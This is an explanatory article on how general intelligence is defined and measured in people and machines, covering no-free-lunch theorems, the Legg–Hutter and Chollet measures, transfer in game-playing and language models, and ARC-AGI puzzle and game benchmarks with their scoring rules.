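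If all 16 rules were equally likely to begin with, the two that remain are equally likely now. Guessing that the large blue flowers have nectar, as most people would, is right half the time, and so is the opposite guess. Whatever the bee finds in the first three kinds, two rules remain, and they disagree about the fourth. Every possible learner therefore averages 50% on the kind it hasn't tried.

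More experience doesn't help the bee predict which untried flowers have nectar. If there are 20 kinds of flower and the bee has tried 15, then 2^5 = 32 rules still fit what it has found. Any untried kind has nectar under 16 of these rules and none under the other 16. The theorems concern only these new cases, so a bee with a good memory will still do better than a forgetful one on flowers it has already visited.

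Researchers often choose between learning methods by holding back some of their data, testing each method on it and keeping the one that does best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that keeping the one that does worst would work just as well, averaged over all possible rules. No sensible scientist would choose the worst method, so scientists must be assuming that some rules are more likely than others, but Wolpert says nobody has ever stated this assumption formally.

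### Preferring simple rules

The bee can beat chance if some rules are more common than others. Suppose that, among meadows like this one, those where all the blue flowers have nectar are three times as common as those where only the small ones do. Then a bee that expects nectar in the large blue flowers is right 75% of the time. If the odds were reversed, the same bee would be right only 25% of the time. So the uneven spread of the world's problems helps a learner only if, as Wolpert stresses, its assumptions match that spread.

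Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that modern learning programs often do match real problems, because the programs prefer simple answers and real problems tend to be simple. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. A trillion zeros in a row have a very short program, but at most about one in 500 long records of coin tosses has a program at least ten bits shorter than the record itself. If all rules were equally likely, nearly every set of data would look like coin tosses, with no pattern to learn.

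Real data are very different from random data. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks, which learn by adjusting large numbers of internal weights, to predict the labels in various real datasets. They could then use the networks to compress most of the labels into far less space than random labels would need.

They also tested whether a network's preference for simplicity depends on the kind of data it was designed for. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, arranged the numbers as if they were pictures, and gave them to networks designed for recognising images. These networks learned patterns that also held for new cases. Language models, which predict text, favoured number sequences that come from short formulas, even before training, when their weights were still random.

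People usually collect data where they expect to find a pattern, so these data sets may be simpler than the world's problems in general. But they are also typical of the problems people want to solve. The philosopher David Hume raised a deeper worry in the eighteenth century, that patterns in past data may not continue. People face this problem as much as machines do, so it is no reason to think that only people can be general learners.

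In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give an exact condition for all search methods to perform equally well on average when every problem in a set is equally likely. Shuffling the results among the possible solutions must always produce another problem in the set. For example, walking uphill is a good way to look for the highest point in a real landscape, because places near a high point are usually high too. Shuffling the heights would destroy the hills, and walking uphill would be no better than wandering. Igel and Toussaint argue that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

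So the theorems rule out a learner that does better than the rest on average across every conceivable problem. General intelligence requires much less than that, and the theorems apply to the human brain too.

### Scoring an agent in every environment

If some problems should count for more than others, somebody has to choose the weights. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave more weight to simple problems. They started by collecting definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, and condensed them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

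Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- **π** is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It responds to each action with something for the agent to observe and a reward.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
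- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect to get in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a particular idealised computer, called the reference machine.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's universal intelligence.

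An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justified these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people who see the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test will continue with 10. A more complicated formula also fits these four numbers but gives 58 as the next, which the examiner would mark wrong.

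Deep Blue does badly on this measure. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very simple learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten this learner repeats whatever has worked best, and otherwise it acts at random. It would play chess very badly but score higher than Deep Blue, because it can exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well people would do. They described the human brain as "quite specialized" for processing what our senses tell us, and wondered whether some learning programs might score nearly as high.

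The no-free-lunch theorems don't apply here because the score gives environments unequal weights. But the score is impossible to compute exactly, because finding the shortest program for an environment requires knowing which shorter programs eventually produce the same result. Some programs run forever, and no general method can identify them all. Legg and Hutter suggested testing an agent in a large random sample of environments instead, or using a computable measure of complexity that includes running time. Legg and Veness later took up the problem of turning the definition into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Being unable to compute the score exactly isn't a fatal objection, since an imperfect test can still provide some information about it.

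The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Switching languages changes the length by no more than the length of a translator between them, and Legg and Hutter expected switches between simple machines to make little difference to capable agents. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so even a twenty-bit translator could change it by a factor of about a million.

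*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how strongly an agent's score can depend on the weights given to different environments. For example, an environment could have two buttons, where pressing the left one first brings the maximum reward forever and pressing the right one first brings no reward, ever. If this environment has 99.9% of the total weight, agents that press the left button first score more than 0.999 and agents that press the right button first score less than 0.001, regardless of their general ability.

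"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" proved that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. The agent with the highest possible score on one machine, which Hutter called AIXI, can score almost as low as possible on another. Any agent that a computer could run, including one that does nothing, scores almost as high as possible on some machine. The paper concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

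Leike and Hutter call these contrived reference machines unnatural, but nobody has found a good way to define a natural one. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine would still leave us to choose the standard. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), making AIXI explore more helps it recover from bad starting assumptions. That improves the agent, but someone still has to choose the weights that determine its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the formula.

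Legg and Hutter's measure also doesn't account for how an agent became able to do well. An agent that looked up every action in an impossibly large table of prepared answers could score as high as one that worked out what to do. Legg and Hutter say they "simply do not care" which method an agent uses, because they want to know how well it performs. This is a serious gap for someone trying to find out whether a machine can learn as people do.

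### Buying skill with data

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, tried to fill this gap in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can make a machine as skilled as they like by giving it enough training data or building in enough knowledge. In the example of the 20 yes-or-no facts, a machine that had seen all the million or so combinations would always give the right answer without generalising.

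Chollet thinks playing chess well is evidence of intelligence in a person but not in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a good player must have learned it using an ability they could have used to learn other things. A chess program's skill may come from the intelligence of its programmers. People in AI often complain that critics stop saying a task requires intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. Chollet replies that people who make this complaint are confusing intelligence with what it produces.

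He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks, taking into account the learner's priors, its experience, and the *generalisation difficulty* of the tasks, meaning how far the test situations differ from those it learned from. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) summarises the formal version as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure the learner needed. Generalisation difficulty raises the score of a learner that copes with less familiar situations.

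Suppose two programs, Ash and Birch, have learned a new board game, and each now wins 70% of its games against the same opponent. Ash practised for 40 games and Birch for 40,000. They are equally skilled, but if they started with the same priors, Ash learned more efficiently because it needed only a thousandth of the experience. Birch has also seen so many positions that the test games probably contained few unfamiliar ones, so its win rate is weaker evidence that it can handle new situations.

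Suppose Ash's designers gave it a strategy from a similar game. If that strategy was worth 39,960 games of practice, then counting it, the two programs needed the same total, and Ash no longer looks like the better learner. But nobody knows how to convert built-in knowledge into games of practice. Chollet's formal version puts both on one scale by using the lengths of shortest programs, which brings back the problems of calculating those lengths and choosing a programming language.

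His definition also leaves open which tasks to choose, how much each one matters and what level of skill is good enough. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, asks what kind of efficiency he means. A learner might, for example, need only ten examples but use a huge amount of energy. One speaker in the dialogue accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that intelligence is nothing more than that.

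Chollet made these choices with people in mind. His test, ARC, consists of puzzles meant to need only the kind of knowledge all people share. ARC Prize, the organisation that promotes the test, defines AGI as a system that can match human learning efficiency. This approach makes comparisons with people fairer, but it also limits the test to the kinds of task its designers thought of.

A single score can also hide how broad a learner is. A learner with an efficiency of 1 on each of ten tasks has the same average as one with an efficiency of 10 on one task and 0 on the rest. This is a problem for the argument in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* that a more intelligent system in Chollet's sense must also be more general, since it can apply its intelligence to more skills. Reporting which kinds of unfamiliar task each learner learned, and how many, would reveal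 the difference, though people could still disagree about which tasks to include.

### Are people general learners?

In December 2025, two prominent AI researchers argued in public about whether even people have general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, had dismissed the idea as "complete BS", in the words of a headline in The Decoder. In an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called human intelligence "quite specialized" and AGI therefore "kind of a misnomer".

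Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on the social network X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He called brains "extremely general", and Elon Musk agreed. LeCun and three colleagues answered two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They write that Hassabis and Musk consider the brain general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, meaning that with enough time, memory and data the brain could learn anything a computer can compute.

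Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They think we feel general because we can't see what we are missing. They are right that the fraction is tiny. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine into about a million situations, and there are about 2^1,000,000 possible rules for answering yes or no to each situation. Nearly all these rules have no pattern, so a person could learn one only by memorising about a million separate answers. But beavers and computers can't generalise from examples of a patternless rule either. If failing at such rules makes a learner specialised, then every learner is specialised, and we can't use the word to distinguish a person from a beaver.

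The argument about Turing machines has the opposite weakness, because too many things count as general under it. Someone with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any computer program by hand. But an old home computer with enough memory can also run any program, and it can't learn to play cards until somebody programs it to. The ability to carry out any procedure doesn't guarantee the ability to find the right one from experience.

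Goldfeder and colleagues also give examples of human limits. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary computers easily beat him, so the researchers think he is good only by human standards. Bats navigate by echo much better than people do. These examples show that people are less skilled at some tasks than machines or other animals, but people can still learn these tasks. Carlsen learned chess, and some blind people learn to detect objects by clicking their tongues and listening for the echo.

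Their stronger claim is that people adapt well only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". If this means tasks our ancestors faced, chess, dentistry and flying are counterexamples. If it means any task people can learn using abilities that evolved for something else, as Cosmides and Tooby's hunter did with his poisoned arrows, the claim is true but no longer implies a limit on what people can learn.

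### Adaptability instead of generality

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to stop aiming for AGI and aim instead for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system would have this if it could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns new tasks. They think Chollet's definition is the closest to theirs, but they object to his calling it general and using people as the standard.

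Despite the new name, this is a very demanding form of general intelligence, because a system that could learn to outdo people at every human task would be more general than any person. The paper leaves "useful" undefined and states that its argument doesn't depend on the definition, but the definition determines which tasks count. Legg and Hutter had the same difficulty with their weights. Measuring only speed would also let developers raise a system's score by training it on very similar tasks, so that it would seem to learn a "new" task almost immediately.

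The paper's main argument for specialisation is that a system that divided finite energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. This is true of a system that has to prepare for every task in advance, like Descartes's machine, which needs a separate arrangement for each action. But a learner can wait and spend its energy on the tasks it meets, as a medical student can study medicine without also studying law.

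Much of the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis is therefore about the meaning of "general". LeCun uses it for something close to universal intelligence, which people plainly lack. Hassabis uses it for the ability to learn a very wide range of things, and LeCun's own paper says that people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". Fortune (2026) reported in January that both men also doubted large language models alone would lead to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis thought the systems of the time were "nowhere near" it.

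Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same words. Legg and Hutter care what an agent can achieve, whereas Chollet also cares how much prior knowledge and training it had, so they could rank the same two machines differently. No experiment can settle this disagreement, because it is about what is worth measuring.

Experiments could settle whether one system can match a collection of specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues say that the AI that folds our proteins "should not be the AI that folds our laundry", because training on one task can interfere with another. Goldblum and colleagues expect a single kind of learner to do well at very different problems, because those problems have similar patterns. These claims are compatible if one learning method can produce both a protein specialist and a laundry specialist, but they conflict if a single trained system has to do both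 jobs. Researchers could give one system the same total data and computing power as two specialists and compare their results. If the specialists did better, that would show that generality reduces performance, but not that a general learner is impossible.

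## How do machine systems come to perform many tasks?

The chess computer Deep Blue got nearly all its skill from its designers. It looked at possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, examining about 200 million positions a second on average. It scored the positions it reached using more than 8,000 features, many of them from chess books, and the designers built these features into 480 special chips. Deep Blue then chose the move that led to the best score if its opponent also played well.

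Plaat (2026) explains in *Learning to Play* that Turing had proposed this combination of search and scoring by 1952, and that programs for checkers and Othello also used it. People could reuse the design for another game, but they had to give the program that game's rules and a way to score its positions. Deep Blue couldn't play checkers because nobody had given it these, and it couldn't have learned them from playing chess.

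### One method, many specialists

In 2013 researchers at DeepMind trained a neural network to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score and adjusts its weights to score higher. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, though its designers gave it the rules. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, which learns to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions and practises using those predictions. DreamerV3 used the same settings for every set of tasks, including tasks in two- and three-dimensional worlds.

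However, as Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, DreamerV3 learned a separate network for each of its more than 150 tasks. Although the learning method was general, each trained network could do only one task. Similarly, the AlphaZero network that plays Go can't play chess, just as Deep Blue can't play checkers, and learning one game doesn't make the next easier to learn. Even a small change to a task can make such a network fail. Luo and colleagues describe experiments in which networks trained on Atari games could fail when researchers switched a familiar game to a different mode.

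### One network for many games

A system has to keep at least some of its weights to carry skills from one game to another. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) trained one network on 40,000 hours of online video from more than 1,000 games. Some players show a picture of their controller on the screen, with buttons that light up when pressed, so the researchers could extract their actions automatically. The network learned to imitate those actions.

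The researchers then left one game out of the training and taught it to the network afterwards. They compared this network with one trained from scratch on the same data from that game, with the same design and computing power. With 30 hours of data from a 3D action game, the earlier training raised the success rate by 52% in combat and 25% in navigation. (These are relative gains, so 52% would raise a success rate of 40% to about 61%.) On tasks specific to that game, the gain was only 5%. This roughly fits Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements, since most action games have enemies to fight and places to reach.

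NitroGen reacts to a single frame of video and can't follow instructions or plan far ahead. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google agent that can do more because it starts from Gemini, a language model that also interprets pictures. Google's researchers trained a small version of Gemini first on recordings of people playing games and then with reinforcement learning. The agent sees the screen, reads an instruction and operates a keyboard and mouse.

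SIMA 2, which is built on Gemini, completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories in Minecraft, although its game training didn't include Minecraft. Its predecessor, which wasn't built on Gemini, completed tasks in only two. The researchers credit the improvement partly to Gemini's general knowledge. Gemini had almost certainly trained on text about Minecraft, so the game probably wasn't entirely new to SIMA 2.

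Reading about games wasn't enough, though. Without the game training, the small Gemini model succeeded at only 3.2% of the tasks in ten games that SIMA 2 had trained on, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. SIMA 2 therefore seems to combine what it learned from text about a game such as Minecraft with control skills it learned by playing other games. The game training also lowered the model's scores on maths and science tests by about 15% and 20%.

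Luo and colleagues review an experiment that compared 120 combinations of model size, amount of data and variety of games. Greater variety helped with related games but only a little with distant ones. The experiment suggests that learning to operate the controls, which models did early in training, helps across many games, while what they learned later about particular worlds helps only in those worlds and similar ones.

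### Learning from text

Much of SIMA 2's breadth comes from pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. In pretraining, the model receives part of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which may be a whole word or only part of one. A training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more likely, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

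The text used to train a language model contains a great many tasks, and nobody has to separate them out. A model needs some French to predict what follows "The French for cheese is", and it needs arithmetic to predict the total on a bill. One training method can therefore produce thousands of skills in a single set of weights, and all of them remain available for later tasks.

### Learning from the input

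When someone uses the finished model, its weights normally stay the same and only its input changes. A user can give it three invented words with their meanings and ask it to translate a sentence containing them, and it will often succeed at once. What the model learns this way, which is called in-context learning, is gone in the next conversation unless the user or a program supplies the same material again.

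In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared in-context learning with fine-tuning, which is further training of the weights on a smaller set of examples. They used invented facts, which the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, couldn't have already learned. In one test, sentences gave a fictional celebrity's name, then a description, such as "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The model later received the description and had to choose among four names.

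After fine-tuning, the model scored almost zero, much worse than guessing. It always preferred wrong names that had come at the end of sentences during training. When the researchers instead put all the sentences in its input, it was almost always right.

The difference was smaller when the facts were part of a larger body of knowledge. The researchers took facts about 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the important words with nonsense, so that "dogs are a type of mammal" became "gruds are a type of abmes". The fine-tuned model did better than chance on reversed versions of these facts, perhaps because related facts gave it another way to reach the answer. In-context learning still worked better for reversals and for combining two facts into a conclusion. But it barely helped when the model had only one fact about a category, the larger category it belonged to, and had to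 infer the rest.

A fact in a model's weights can be much less flexible than the same fact in its input. The difference is a little like that between a closed-book and an open-book exam, except that a student who had memorised that Daphne directed the film could normally say who directed it, while a model fine-tuned on that fact may not be able to. Lampinen and colleagues addressed this by having a model draw conclusions from the documents while they were in its input, then adding those conclusions to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then often did better than in-context learning.

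Researchers have also trained networks specifically to learn from their input, much as Harlow trained monkeys on hundreds of pairs of objects. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on a long series of small artificial languages in which the meanings of the words kept changing. The network learned to combine new words about as systematically as people do, but it failed at kinds of combination it hadn't practised.

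*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) described the Adaptive Agent, which DeepMind trained on a vast range of computer-generated 3D worlds and games. The agent could attempt each task several times. It kept its memory when the world reset between attempts, so it could use the first attempt to find out how things worked. More recently, researchers have also used AI models to build the practice worlds. Luo and colleagues describe a project in which a model turned web games into 568 environments. Training on 307 hours of play in them raised another model's progress on a separate set of games from 30.0% to 53.1%.

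### Learning from problems with checkable answers

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The reward rules in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) are typical. A maths answer gets a reward if it is correct, and a program gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

In one common method, the model attempts each problem several times. Suppose 4 of its 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. The training program then makes the model more likely to produce the correct attempts and less likely to produce the wrong ones. If all 16 attempts fail, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Similarly, the bumblebees that never opened the two-step box couldn't learn from a reward they never received.

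Like pretraining, this changes the weights. The model may improve at these problems and also acquire habits that are useful elsewhere, such as checking each step or trying another method when the first fails.

### Reasoning at length and training during a test

Models trained in this way often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so they do not have to produce the answer in a single step. The weights and the user's question stay the same, but the model adds working notes to its own input. To multiply 47 by 86, for example, it can write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, and then add the two to get 4,042.

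The benefit of longer reasoning can depend on how a system organises its notes. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol play a survival game called Craftax with different amounts of reasoning. They tried two harnesses, the software through which a model receives a task, acts and keeps notes. With a harness that gave the model the instructions and the history of the game, its score levelled off at about 11% of the maximum. With one that kept a short record of plans, landmarks and recent actions and gave advice for each part of the game, the score kept rising, to 15.8% at the highest reasoning setting. However, each result is an average of only five games.

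A model's notes help with a later task only if the harness saves them, but the habit of taking notes carries over because it is in the model's weights.

Test-time training changes a model's weights while the model works on a particular task. An ARC puzzle, for instance, comes with a few solved examples. A program can make more examples by rotating the pictures or swapping the colours, train a temporary copy of the model on them, and use that copy to solve the puzzle. If the program then deletes the copy, what it learned from this puzzle can't be used on the next one. Continual learning is the harder problem of keeping such changes without damaging older skills.

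Some systems adapt to a new game without changing any weights. Luo and colleagues describe one that looks up examples of successful play in similar situations, and another that writes a small program representing the game's rules and corrects the program when its predictions fail. The program can be useful for as long as those rules apply.

### Does practice at maths help with other subjects?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models and found that most that had become good at maths had not improved much at other things. The models differed in too many ways to show why, so the researchers trained two copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on the same maths problems. One copy learned by imitating solutions from a larger model, and the other by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers.

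The table shows their average scores. The imitation column is for solutions that included the larger model's long reasoning.

| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, coding, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, common sense, factual accuracy and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

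(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores it gives average 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning on maths was followed by gains in other subjects, while imitation badly damaged the abilities in the last row. However, much of the gain in the middle row came from a single planning test, on which the original model scored 10.7 and both trained copies scored more than 65. Without that test, the gain is about 10 points for reinforcement learning and 1 for imitation. Some of the improvement may also come from learning to give answers in the expected form, because a model fresh from pretraining has had little training in answering exam questions.

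*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) also found an advantage for reinforcement learning. Its models learned to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, and the reinforcement stage, rather than the imitation stage, improved their scores on standard maths tests. These tasks are more similar to each other than maths is to conversation.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Huan's maths problems to train a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models. Both got better at maths, but on many other tests one improved and the other got worse. So whether maths practice helps with other tasks must depend partly on what the model was like before the training.

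Whether practice in one subject improves performance in another also depends on the subjects. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that practice in any of four subjects made a small Qwen model better at maths, but its logic and puzzle-solving improved mainly when it practised those subjects themselves. Maths may be easier to improve because pretraining already included so much of it.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) gives more support to that explanation. It reports that training models on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the answers, improved their maths and coding almost as much as training on maths problems did. If chat training works almost as well, training on maths problems probably doesn't teach a model much new maths, and is more likely to make it use abilities it already has.

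Training on games can help too. Creus Castanyer and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small model on 100 games, 100 maths problems or 100 coding problems, then tested them on the same 3,100 reasoning problems. The original model got 56.0% right, the copy trained on code 59.0%, the one trained on maths 62.3%, and the one trained on games 63.5%. But the reasoning problems included some games, and tests on harder maths and real software repairs were inconclusive. The lead of games over maths is also narrow, and its margin of error accounts for the choice of problems but not for chance differences between training runs, so another run might reverse the order.

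Most of these experiments used small models that anyone can download, because outsiders can't retrain the largest commercial ones. Larger models may transfer more, since they have more to build on, or they may have less left to gain.

### Reusable methods or wide coverage?

A broadly trained model may do well at a task that seems new because it has learned methods that work on many kinds of problem, or because its training covered so many tasks that this one is hardly new. In the second case, the model would be closer to the machine Descartes imagined, with an enormous collection of arrangements for particular situations.

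Lampinen's results with nonsense words are good evidence that the model learned at least some reusable methods. The model could reverse the statement "gruds are abmes" when it was in the input, though no earlier text can have taught it that fact. It must have learned a way of reversing statements that doesn't depend on the words in them. But the method wasn't new to the model, because ordinary text is full of pairs such as "dogs are mammals" and "mammals include dogs".

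The results from games fit the wide-coverage explanation better. NitroGen's earlier training helped most with the parts of a new game that resembled other games. In the comparison of 120 combinations, the benefits shrank as the games became less alike.

Reinforcement learning could teach models new methods or just make them use their old ones more often. Cheng and colleagues looked at 16 answers to each of 240 questions, using a language model to sort the answers by method. After training, Qwen used an average of 2.66 methods per question, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used a method that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. This doesn't prove the method was new, because a method that the original model used once in every 50 attempts would have a 72% chance of not appearing in 16.

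They also proposed a mathematical model in which training only changes how often a language model chooses each method it already has. Suppose that, on a new problem, the language model would use algebra 50% of the time, a diagram 20% and trial and error 30%. If its training favours algebra and diagrams equally, then in the simplest case it stops using trial and error and keeps the other two in the same proportion, so algebra rises to 50/70, or 71%, and diagrams to 20/70, or 29%. This helps if the problem needs a diagram, but the language model can no longer solve the problem if it needs trial and error. The mathematical model can therefore explain both gains and losses without the language model learning any new methods. But it assumes a fixed list of methods, so it can't show that language models never learn others.

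Giving a model many attempts is a more direct test. On most maths tests, Cheng's trained models were more likely than the original models to solve a problem on the first attempt, but they solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts. For example, a model might originally solve one problem on 40% of attempts and another on 1%, so it would almost certainly solve both within 1,024 attempts. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, the average success rate for a single attempt rises from 20.5% to 45%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem.

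One task, BoxNet, showed the opposite result. Training on maths raised Qwen's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% for a single attempt, and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. Qwen may have learned something new, or it may have become slightly more likely to use a method it had almost never used before.

To tell these apart, researchers could find problems that the original model fails in 100,000 attempts, train it on different problems, and then retest it on the original ones. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average would have only about one chance in 22,000 of failing all 100,000. Repeated success after training would be strong evidence that the model could do something it effectively couldn't do before.

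A similar approach would work for broad training in general. Researchers could train one model on a million examples of ten kinds of task and another on a million examples of a thousand kinds, then give both the same practice at tasks unlike any of them. If broad training builds reusable methods, the second model should learn faster than the first, even on very different tasks. If it mainly provides coverage, that advantage should shrink as the new tasks become less like the old ones.

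Nobody outside the companies can do this properly with the largest models, because the companies don't publish all their training data. Researchers can instead invent tasks after a model's training has finished, as long as the tasks differ from old ones in more than appearance. But even a really new task may combine familiar parts, like the poisoned arrows of Cosmides and Tooby's hunter, and a person would be allowed to use those parts too.

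## Can machines master an unfamiliar environment as quickly as people?

A secret game with hidden rules is a good test of learning, because it can't have been in a model's training data and people can play it too. ARC Prize, which promotes Chollet's puzzles, has built 135 games with hidden rules and published only 25 of them. The best AI models scored below 1% on the secret ones in March 2026, and by September one model had scored 99.9%. However, the two scores come from different testing arrangements, and a score of 100% doesn't mean what most people would expect.

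### How the earlier puzzles wore out

The games are the third version of ARC Prize's test. Chollet published the first, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each of its puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help.

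For several years, machines couldn't solve most of the puzzles. The program that won a 2020 competition solved about 20% of them by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the best score was only about 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in the meantime. Scores rose quickly once models began to reason at length or to train on each puzzle while solving it.

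ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. People need about five minutes on average for each new puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for the older ones. At the launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported that plain language models scored 0% and reasoning systems scored below 10%. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on the first version.

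Practice may account for some of the improvement. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes ARC Prize's test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the puzzles as grids of numbers. In its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as in ARC puzzles, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or the colours. The model had almost certainly seen ARC material in training. This doesn't prove that it had seen the secret puzzles, because the public ones use the same colours.

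ARC Prize suspects that training prepares models for the secret puzzles indirectly. A developer can have a model write new puzzles of the same type, check its solutions automatically and train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, the model may have practised on puzzles close to almost all the secret ones without having seen any of them. In Chollet's terms, its skill would then come from training data rather than from an ability to learn unfamiliar tasks.

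### A game without instructions

In the third version, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. At launch, ARC Prize gave models only the words "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and directions on how to reply.

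*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes the opening of a game called ls20. The arrow keys move a small square around a maze. One box in the maze has a blue shape inside it, and a larger copy of the shape, turned the wrong way, sits at the edge of the screen. Moving the square onto a small cross changes the copy. The player has to discover this, make the copy match the shape, and take the square to the box. A yellow bar gets shorter with every move.

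Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that a player pressing keys at random will occasionally win it, and the later ones require combining what the player learned in earlier levels. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They relied on knowledge they think everybody has, for example that objects don't vanish and that some things move with a purpose.

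They also checked that games were really different, treating two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs. This practical test is related to Kolmogorov complexity, since two games with a lot in common need less code together than apart.

ARC Prize uses 55 of the secret games to test commercial models and another 55 for a competition. The secret games are harder than the 25 public ones and mostly work differently, so scores on the public games mean little by themselves. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves.

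### Counting moves

ARC Prize scores a level by dividing the number of moves in the human baseline by the number the model took, then squaring the result. If the baseline is 10 moves, a model that takes 20 gets (10/20)², or 25%, and one that takes 100 gets (10/100)², or 1%. Squaring increases the penalty for trial and error. In official tests, ARC Prize stops a model that has used about five times as many moves as people need, so the second model would not finish the level and would score zero.

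A model that beats the baseline on a level earns a slightly higher score, up to a cap. The text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives this cap as 115%, but its formula squares a ratio of up to 1.15, which would allow about 132%. The difference hardly matters, because no model can score more than 100% for a whole game.

Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 for the first level to 6 for the last, and add up to 21. A model that completes only the first level, at the human pace, gets 1/21 of the marks, or 4.8%. If it completes the first three but takes twice as many moves as people, it gets 25% of 6/21, or 7.1%. So a model that averages below 1% rarely completes even the first level at close to human speed.

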